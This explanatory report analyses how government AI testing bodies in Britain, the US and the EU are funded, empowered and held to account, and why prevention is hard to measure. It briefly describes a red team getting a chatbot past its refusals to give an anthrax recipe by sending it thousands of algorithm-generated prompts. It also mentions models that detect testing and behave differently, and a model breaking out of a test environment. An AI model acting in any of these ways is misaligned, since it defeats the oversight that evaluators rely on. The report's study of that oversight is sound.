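# Accountability and incentives for government AI safety institutes and evaluators

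## What are government AI safety institutes, and what can they do?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and behaviour that operators can no longer control. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. By May 2026, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed similar bodies, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. The British and American institutes cannot compel companies to do anything, so they test what companies let them test under voluntary agreements. The European Union instead has a regulator, the AI Office, which has had legal powers to evaluate models and fine their developers since 2 August 2026.

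All of these bodies exist to prevent events that are rare or have never happened, which makes them hard to judge. To hold one to account, people need to know what its staff do, what the law allows them to do, and who funds it.

### How an evaluation works

The British government founded its institute with *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). The paper defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. An evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and it sets no conditions for a model's release.

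Testing an AI model requires access to it. The most limited form is what a paying customer gets: an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Testers can do a good deal through an API, but they cannot see inside the system. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, they may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter has blocked the answer. Deeper access helps to settle such questions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it can include: source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require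 the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lacks some of this access. Its researchers receive no information about how developers train their leading models, The Indian Express reported.

Testing covers both what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. To test capability, AISI gives models long practical tasks. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. To test safeguards, AISI has a red team, whose members play the attacker. A reporter watched four experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, but it produced a list of materials and a recipe after the team used an algorithm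 to send it thousands of prompts. The red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that the testers did not find a weakness with the access and time they had. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a system's capabilities or assure anyone that its safeguards work, and said the institute would not designate any system "safe". A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem AISI studies separately.

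AISI first reports its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and tells AISI what it has done. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies. It makes some results public, occasionally within days. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because it feared the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. But according to The Indian Express, AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

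The developer decides whether to release a model, and the institute's founding paper states explicitly that the institute is not responsible for that decision. A dangerous release is therefore not in itself evidence of a bad evaluation, because the institute may have found the danger and described it accurately to a developer that released the model anyway.

### Britain's AISI

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The argument for a state body was that the companies that built the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. The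 department promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual sum for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show a continuing need for that much public money. That need is hard to show because the institute's best outcome is that no harm occurs.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He had instructed it to test models wherever they came from, and had added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

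Bias was among AISI's evaluation priorities in 2023. Fifteen months later, a minister could remove it by announcement because no act of Parliament sets AISI's purpose. AISI's mission in 2023 was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks and to develop and test mitigations. It is harder to tell whether an institute has failed to equip governments with understanding than whether it has failed to prevent surprise.

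In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its functions among other departments. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Responsibility for AI strategy and for public sector adoption of AI moved with it. The same department is now responsible for getting civil servants to use AI and for finding out how dangerous it is. This doesn't necessarily bias AISI's findings, but an official who receives bad news about a model may also be planning to deploy it.

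HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates the plans to 24 October, four days before the budget, and describes them against the background of a series of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. AISI's legal position has not changed. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the measures set out by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 12 October included "examining stronger legal protections", which is well short of proposing a bill.

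### America's CAISI

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats the change as a turn away from "safety", but CAISI has continued testing models. Its scientists examine unreleased models, and the companies it works with include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

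CAISI has no statute of its own and no powers over developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* notes that Representative Jay Obernolte has called for Congress to codify it as a permanent unit within NIST. Cooperation with CAISI is formally voluntary, but its parent, the Commerce Department, has other ways to influence companies. In June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. A company might reasonably consider these restrictions when deciding whether to cooperate with CAISI.

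In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its chain of command has become unclear. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who described a looser arrangement, in which CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had lost two directors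 since April and had stopped publishing its reports.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission (2024) set up the AI Office inside one of its own departments, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan, so it is not an independent agency either. The law behind it, the EU's AI Act, sets it apart. The Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different uses, and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

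*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a ladder. The Office can require a company to hand over documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply, reduce the risk or, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

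The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. The Office may evaluate a model either to check compliance, if the documents have proved insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When assessing their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. The July 2026 regulation adds an emergency power that has no equivalent at AISI or CAISI. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and an initial review suggests an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening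 formal proceedings.

The Office first formally used the new powers on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), it sent binding information requests about safety, security and external evaluations to developers whom the Commission did not name, and another set about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies. Written requests are the lowest level of these powers, so they show that the Office is willing to ask developers for information, but not how well it can test models.

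### The three bodies side by side

Published figures for staff and money disagree, mostly because they cover different things on different dates. The AI Office is the clearest case. An undated European Commission web page gives more than 125 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported a parliamentary reply that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave after the Mythos announcement. She put the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. On 28 July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in all, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

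The Office's total headcount is a poor guide to its testing capacity because it also has units for robotics, innovation policy and health. AISI's roughly 100 employees are probably better compared with the Office's 36 to 40-odd AI safety staff, perhaps with the compliance team added.

The Indian Express put AISI's funding at £360 million (about $480 million) in May 2026 but did not specify the period it covers. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a budget of about $80 million, or £60 million at the same exchange rate. The figures are consistent if the £360 million covers about six years. In that case, the extra £120 million equals two years' spending.

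| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government policy paper, November 2023; no statute | Administrative decision; no statute | Commission decision, January 2024; AI Act |
| Powers over companies | None; access is voluntary | None of its own; agreements are voluntary | Since 2 August 2026: demand documents and access, evaluate, order changes or withdrawal, fine |
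| Budget | £360 million, period not given (The Indian Express, May 2026); £120 million extra (HM Treasury, October 2026) | $10 million a year (ABC News, November 2026) | Part of the Commission's; 38 further posts depend on the 2027 EU budget (Soares, July 2026) |
| Staff | About 100 (The Indian Express, May 2026) | "Tiny", no headcount (ABC News, November 2026) | 145, with 38 in AI safety (Soares, 30 July 2026); 36 in the enforcing unit (Stan, 28 July 2026) |
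| Parent department | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Commerce Department, through NIST | European Commission, communications and technology directorate |
| Are findings public? | Some; much stays private | Not since publication stopped, by August 2026 | Business secrets stay confidential; recipients of the first safety requests unnamed (Mondaq, 2026) |

### Who can hold an institute to account

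A party is accountable when it must explain its conduct to another party that can judge the explanation and impose consequences. All three parts are necessary. An institute is not accountable if nobody is able to assess the reports it publishes, or if the expert committee that judges its explanations cannot impose consequences for poor ones.

Ministers have the most direct control over these institutes. In Britain, they have changed AISI's name, remit, parent department and budget within three years. But ministers can seldom assess the testing itself, and they want other things from the companies being tested. The package that gave AISI its £120 million also included a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using AI models.

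Legislatures can question ministers and officials in public, and they control funding and legislation. Kyle promised in his letter to keep both Houses of Parliament informed, and Virkkunen disclosed her staffing figures because a member of the European Parliament asked for them. State auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office or the US Government Accountability Office, can examine the files and assess whether the money was well spent. Their expertise is in spending and procedure, so they would need outside help to judge whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was any good.

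Courts can decide whether a body acted lawfully only if somebody brings a case. Of the three bodies, the AI Office gives companies by far the most to sue over. The procedure reflects this by giving a company that faces a fine access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. A lawsuit over a danger that an institute failed to notice is much harder to imagine, so legal challenges tend to discourage these bodies from doing too much and rarely push them to do more.

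Peers (other evaluators and independent scientists) understand the work best. The AI Act gives them a formal role through a panel of 60 experts, which has already held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Elsewhere, the main penalty peers can impose is damage to a colleague's reputation. The public can judge only the work it gets to see.

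All these judges have a hard task because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do a job. (An agent here is anyone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent.) The agent knows things that the principal does not, the principal cannot watch all the work, and the two want somewhat different things. For example, when a homeowner pays for a new roof in a dry summer, the roofer knows whether the job is sound, but the homeowner will not find out until it rains.

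A safety institute is part of a chain of such relations. Voters rely on a parliament, which relies on a minister, who relies on the institute's director, who relies on individual testers. Each knows less about the work than the one they rely on. The developer knows more about the model than any of them, but it is outside the chain and owes the institute only what it has agreed to or what the law requires.

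Two testers may both report that they found no serious weakness in the same model, even if one tried the usual attacks for a day and the other spent two weeks inventing new ones. Their director might notice the difference by reading the logs, but the minister sees only the same conclusion from both.

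## Why can an institute not be judged by the harms that occur?

The record of harms can help a minister judge an institute when harms are common. When they are rare, the record contains too little information to separate a good institute from a weak one, so a minister who cannot judge the testing cannot rely on the results instead. Neither ten years without an AI catastrophe nor the occurrence of one would show whether the institute had done its job.

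### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose that under a weak institute catastrophes happen at an average rate of 5% a year, or one every 20 years, and that a good institute halves the rate to 2.5%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If the rate stays constant and one catastrophe does not make another more likely, the number of catastrophes follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. With a yearly rate λ, the probability of exactly k catastrophes in T years is:

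P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

The probability of zero catastrophes is e^(−λT). Over ten years, λT is 0.5 under the weak institute and 0.25 under the good one, so the probability of a decade without a catastrophe is e^(−0.5), about 0.61, under the weak institute and e^(−0.25), about 0.78, under the good one.

The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the quiet years favour the good institute. After ten years it is only 1.28, so someone who began by thinking the two institutes equally likely should now think it 56% likely that they have the good one. After T years the ratio is e^(0.025T), because 0.025 is the difference between the two rates. It takes ln(20) / 0.025, or about 120 years, to reach 20 to 1, which would make the same person about 95% confident.

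| Years without a catastrophe | Probability under the weak institute | Probability under the good institute | Odds favouring the good institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.28 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 120 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 20 to 1 |

AISI is about three years old, so it is still in the top row.

Even the good institute has only a 5% chance of getting through 120 years without a catastrophe. Each catastrophe halves the odds that it is the good one, because catastrophes are twice as frequent under the weak institute. With these setbacks included, the evidence takes about 390 years on average to reach 20 to 1 in its favour.

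A catastrophe is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 39% under the weak institute and 22% under the good one. A rule might dismiss the director of any institute whose country suffers a catastrophe within a decade. If it were applied to a large number of institutes, half good and half weak, about 36% of the dismissed directors would have been running good institutes, and about 44% of those who kept their jobs would be running weak ones.

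These difficulties arise because harmful events are rare. If the weak institute allowed 50 a year and the good one 25, a single year's count would usually be enough to tell them apart. Assuming a constant rate also makes the comparison easier than it would be in practice. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a decade without harmful events would cover many generations of AI systems, and the early years would provide little evidence about the risks of the latest.

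### What a longer record would not solve

Three other problems would remain even if somebody could wait 390 years.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the institute, a problem researchers call the missing counterfactual. Suppose a red team finds a way to get usable weapons advice from a chatbot, the developer closes the gap, and no attack follows. A terrorist might have found the same gap a month later, or nobody might ever have found it, and the public record would look the same either way. In many fields, researchers can estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that had it with places that did not. That is hard for AI, because developers release the same model in many countries at once, and a fix made after a British test protects users everywhere.

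Harms also have several causes, and the institute controls few of them. This would be a problem even if AI catastrophes were common enough to count, as robberies are. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, argued that nobody should assume the police are at fault when murder or robbery rates rise, or let them take the credit when rates fall. An AI catastrophe would depend on the developer that released the model, the security services, the attacker's competence and luck. One can therefore happen even when the institute is excellent, or be avoided under a poor institute because the developers happened to be careful.

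Wilson advised the police to measure something smaller. They could choose one neighbourhood, pay a resident to count the suspected drug dealers and aggressive beggars at fixed times, and compare the counts before and after an intervention. The nearest equivalent for an AI institute is to measure how long a red team needs to break a single safeguard before and after the developer acts on the institute's report. That comparison can show that the report led to a stronger safeguard, but not that the stronger safeguard prevented a catastrophe.

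The third problem is that the harm may occur after the people responsible have left. At the rates used above, a minister who leaves the weak institute as it is has a 78% chance of completing a five-year term without a catastrophe. Paying for the good institute raises the chance to 88%. The minister bears the cost now, and nobody will see the benefit of those ten percentage points. Real terms are often shorter than five years. AISI, for example, is already working under its third prime minister.

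### Where an institute fits among public agencies

Governments run many other agencies whose success is hard to see. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies into four types, based on whether managers can observe outputs, meaning staff's daily work, and whether they can observe outcomes, meaning what that work changes in the world.

| | Outcomes can be observed | Outcomes cannot be observed |
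|---|---|---|
| **Outputs can be observed** | Production agency, such as a tax authority | Procedural agency, such as a workplace safety inspectorate |
| **Outputs cannot be observed** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a police force or a diplomatic service |

Agencies differ in whether they can observe their staff's work and its results. A tax authority can count both the returns its staff process and the money it collects. Generals in wartime cannot watch every soldier, but they can see which side holds a position. A safety inspectorate knows which sites its inspectors visited, but not how many injuries the visits prevented. A diplomatic service has trouble observing either the work or its results. In the abridged chapter *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson suggests that the State Department's bureau chiefs would struggle to prove that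 they had met their objectives.

An AI institute looks most like a procedural agency to its own director, who can read the logs, see which attacks the testers tried and ask why they stopped, but cannot see whether the work prevented any catastrophes. Ministers and the public seldom see more than the conclusions, so to them the institute is closer to a coping agency.

The type also depends on what the testers find. Breaking a safeguard is like a craft, because the developer can confirm the result by repeating the attack, however the testers found it. When the testers find nothing, outsiders must rely on the quality of a process they usually cannot see, so a missed flaw is much harder to detect than a successful attack is to verify.

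Wilson's categories are ideal types, and real agencies often fit more than one. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, tried to measure how observable agencies' outcomes are. They coded more than 20,000 objectives from US federal agencies' reports for 2000 to 2012. An objective counted as observable if the agency's own programmes could achieve it, and as unobservable if it depended on other actors or on social and economic conditions outside the agency's control. This definition makes outcomes with shared causes unobservable, and preventing AI catastrophes would clearly be one of them.

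Posts where the work is hard to see may also go to the wrong people. Hollibaugh and colleagues (2014) studied 1,307 of President Obama's initial appointees and found that he was more likely to place people chosen for political reasons in posts where their effect on the agency's output might be less noticeable. If other leaders do the same, an institute whose work few people can assess is a convenient place for such appointments, because a drop in quality may take years to show.

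### Harms that happen unseen

The calculation above assumed that everybody would notice a catastrophe, but many lesser harms are never recorded. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British detective, studied this problem across policing, regulation and public health. His book *The Character of Harms* (2008) covers invisible harms and catastrophic harms in separate chapters.

The chapter *Invisible harms* describes problems where some cases are visible but most stay hidden. Fraudsters and embezzlers study detection systems and design their schemes to get past them. Victims of domestic violence or blackmail often cannot report what happened, or fear the consequences if they do. In drug dealing and bribery, everyone involved takes part by choice, so nobody has a reason to complain.

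Misuse of AI can stay hidden. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious software will try to conceal it, and a company that suffers an attack may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Someone who obtains instructions for making a pathogen may do nothing with them for years. The number of recorded cases therefore depends on both how many cases there are and what share of them becomes known. If an institute helps companies to detect misuse, the recorded number may rise while the true number falls, and a minister who looks only at the recorded total would conclude that misuse was increasing.

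Catastrophic harms are hard to measure for a different reason. Better detection would reveal harms that are occurring unseen, but it cannot reveal a catastrophe that has not happened. An AI institute therefore needs better detection to learn about everyday misuse, and another kind of evidence for an engineered pandemic.

An agency must still explain what it achieves. In another chapter of the book, *Puzzles of measurement*, Sparrow argues that people who bear the costs of regulation are entitled to ask a harm-control agency which harms it has controlled. He observes that agencies struggle to answer when they organise their work around functions, such as enforcement, rather than around specific harms, and that they tend to report how busy they have been instead.

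### Who rewards prevention?

Ministers answer to voters, so an institute's budget depends partly on whether voters reward governments for preventing harm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied this question using data from nearly all of the 3,141 counties and equivalent areas in the United States. It combined county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. It separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. It then tested whether the president's party did better in counties where either kind of spending had risen, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for the national result in each election.

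Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The researchers detected no such effect for preparedness spending, and their estimates were close to zero. Federal spending also favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

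Preparedness spending nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar, within a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than the four years of a cycle, so the researchers also counted later benefits, reduced by 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, and put the total at about $15 per dollar. This is an average over the projects that the government chose to fund. The next project would probably return less, since governments tend to start with the most urgent.

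The reason voters ignored preparedness is less certain. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, whereas 99.6% of preparedness spending went on collective projects. Healy and Malhotra also suggested that voters cannot picture how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, but they did not test this. Impatience is a weaker explanation, because projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones, and relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. The first two explanations both apply to a safety institute, which makes no payments to individuals and whose successes are invisible.

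The $15 return does not carry over to AI testing, because nobody has comparable damage records for it. The lesson about incentives probably does, although AISI's budget is too small for most voters to notice, so the institute depends more on ministers and Treasury officials. Those ministers have no electoral reason to protect it from cuts when nothing has gone wrong, which is also when a good institute is hardest to tell from an unnecessary one.

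Budgets are likely to jump after a scare and then gradually fall. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents placed repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but the drop is too large for wording alone to explain. AISI received an additional £120 million after a series of publicised security incidents, which is consistent with a jump after a scare, but a single case is weak evidence.

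An institute that misses a danger may therefore end up with more money than one that prevents it. Setting budgets several years in advance would weaken this incentive, as long as renewal did not depend on recent harm.

Voters do pay attention to some kinds of prevention. The US government invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Healy and Malhotra attribute this to how visible airport security is to the public, and suggest that it may even have received too much attention. A dramatic public demonstration could therefore do more for a safety institute's budget the following year than months of careful testing that the public never hears about.

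### What the incidents of 2026 add

The case against judging an institute by harms depends on those harms being rare and mostly unseen. This became less true in 2026, when the public learned of a series of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and AISI had an incident of its own in July. These events show that some failures people had discussed as possibilities do occur, and outsiders can now ask specific questions about them. A parliamentary committee, for example, could ask whether the institute had tested for the behaviour in question and whether it had warned anyone.

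Incidents are also frequent enough for evidence to accumulate faster. Suppose a weak institute allowed ten serious incidents a year and a good one five. The evidence would then reach 20 to 1 in about two years on average, instead of 390. But the missing counterfactual, the shared causes and the uncertainty about detection would remain. A rise in disclosed incidents could mean that models had become more dangerous, that developers were running more tests, or that companies had become more willing to admit what went wrong.

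The rate of catastrophe also cannot be estimated from the number of incidents without knowing what fraction of them would escalate. With ten incidents a year, a catastrophe would occur about once a decade if one incident in 100 escalated, and about once in 10,000 years if one in 100,000 did. The record so far barely narrows this range, because ten incidents without a catastrophe are statistically compatible with an escalation rate as high as one in four. Near-miss reporting of the kind used in aviation can reveal more about how events escalate, but it works best where investigators have seen both near misses and crashes. An incident in which a model breaks out of a test environment may also have little bearing on whether a terrorist could use a different model to make a pathogen.

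## What happens when activity is counted instead?

An institute can count its own work even if it cannot count the catastrophes it prevented. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), listed ten achievements. By then AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, published a study in *Science* on AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, released software that other evaluators use, and run exercises and briefings for officials. Its programmes for outside researchers had drawn thousands of proposals. One programme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million in funding by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute.

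All of this may be useful, but very little of it shows that anyone is safer.

| What AISI reported | What it shows | What would show a lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 models tested | Testers were busy and had access | Developers fixed serious faults before release |
| Dozens of weaknesses found in biosecurity safeguards | The faults existed and testers could find them | The old attacks now fail, and new ones take longer |
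| Free testing software | Other evaluators use it | Those evaluators find faults they used to overlook |
| Research grants | Researchers want to work on the problem | Developers adopt a safeguard that the grants paid for |
| Briefings and exercises | Officials had a chance to learn | Officials respond faster or better in a later exercise |

AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic comes closest to showing an outcome. Beaumont writes that this kind of collaboration led to concrete mitigations, but he does not say how many weaknesses the companies closed or how much harder the next attack became. He also reports 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the company Grey Swan in which people attacked AI agents. That total depends on how many attackers took part and for how long, so a larger number next year could mean worse models or just a bigger exercise.

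AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards were improving. This is evidence about risk, but it doesn't show how much AISI contributed to the improvement.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department until 2026, wanted evidence of impact as well. In its evaluation strategy, DSIT (2025) named three familiar obstacles: the lack of a counterfactual, long delays, and indirect links between a programme and its results. It nevertheless commissioned an evaluation of AISI's first two years, with findings due by early 2026. The evaluators were to examine how well AISI had matured and how it was affecting AI safety worldwide, for example by supporting a new scientific field or helping governments agree on a response. These are better questions than how many models AISI tested, but a thriving scientific field is still only indirect evidence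 that attacks are being prevented.

The strategy also describes a method that might suit AISI. DSIT had no comparison group for some of its international research funds, so it judged their value for money using a rubric, a set of explicit criteria applied to both numbers and qualitative evidence. A rubric cannot show what would have happened otherwise, but unlike a list of achievements chosen by the institute, it lets outsiders see what standard the judges applied.

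### How a reward for one task draws effort from another

Counting some work can do harm if it leads people to neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this may happen, using the example of teachers paid by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's model, the critics could be right.

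An agent divides effort between two tasks. For a safety institute, let t₁ be the effort a tester spends running standard tests, which a manager can count, and t₂ the effort spent inventing new attacks, which the manager cannot measure. The measured output is:

x = t₁ + ε

Here ε is random error with variance σ². The tester's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus for each unit of measured output. Flat pay means α = 0.

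Effort has a personal cost to the tester, C(t₁, t₂), and the tester dislikes uncertain pay to a degree r. The job is therefore worth this much to the tester:

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The tester adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. Writing C₁ and C₂ for the cost of one more unit of each kind of effort, this means:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

Nobody pays for t₂, so the tester does it only as long as he or she enjoys the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, and much depends on this assumption.

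Suppose the manager now raises the bonus. The tester runs more standard tests, and t₂ must adjust so that C₂ stays at zero. The adjustment is:

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂

C₁₂ is how much harder an extra unit of standard testing makes one more unit of inventive work. It is positive when the two tasks compete for the same time and attention. C₂₂ is how much harder inventive work becomes as the tester does more of it. When C₁₂ is positive, each extra unit of standard testing takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units away from inventing attacks.

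Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the institute of one more unit of each kind of effort. The best bonus maximises the combined gain to the institute and the tester, B − C − ½rα²σ², and works out as:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of an extra unit of standard testing minus the value of the inventive work it displaces. The denominator is always positive and shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy or the tester dislikes risk. Flat pay is best when the numerator is zero, which happens when B₁ = B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. If B₁ is lower than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, a penalty for each test completed. A tester can usually avoid such a penalty by completing fewer tests, and then flat pay is again the manager's best option.

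Measuring standard tests more accurately would not justify the bonus. With a perfect count, σ² is zero and the denominator is 1, but the numerator does not change.

Suppose the cost function is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 30t₁ − 30t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the hours a week a tester spends on standard testing and on inventing attacks. Under flat pay, the tester spends 20 hours on each. A bonus of 6 per hour of standard testing raises that task to 28 hours and cuts inventing attacks to 16. The manager sees the 40% rise in standard testing but not the 20% fall in time spent inventing attacks. Because C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the bonus does more harm than good if an hour of inventing attacks is worth more than two hours of standard testing.

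The case against the bonus is stronger when the tester does not care how their time is split between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus, however small, then moves all the effort to the measured task and makes the work worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that flat pay is best in this case, even for an agent who does not mind risk. In their example, a builder renovating a house can earn a bonus for finishing on time by neglecting details that nobody wrote into the contract.

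Their model also suggests keeping some rewards by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An institute could set targets for the staff who run standard test suites and pay its red team a flat salary. The split works less well if the best ideas for new attacks come from the staff who run the standard tests.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The model shows that rewarding visible work can harm less visible work, but not how large the harm is in practice. Drug review is a good place to look for evidence, because records of a drug's safety problems accumulate for years after its approval.

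Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. That year Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, on the understanding that it would decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. The limit for standard drugs was cut to ten months in 1997. Tens of millions of dollars in fees depended on meeting these deadlines.

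*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

The FDA disputed the result. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. FDA staff also found mistakes in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted errors in a letter that summer but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near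 a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few to the other group could noticeably change the result.

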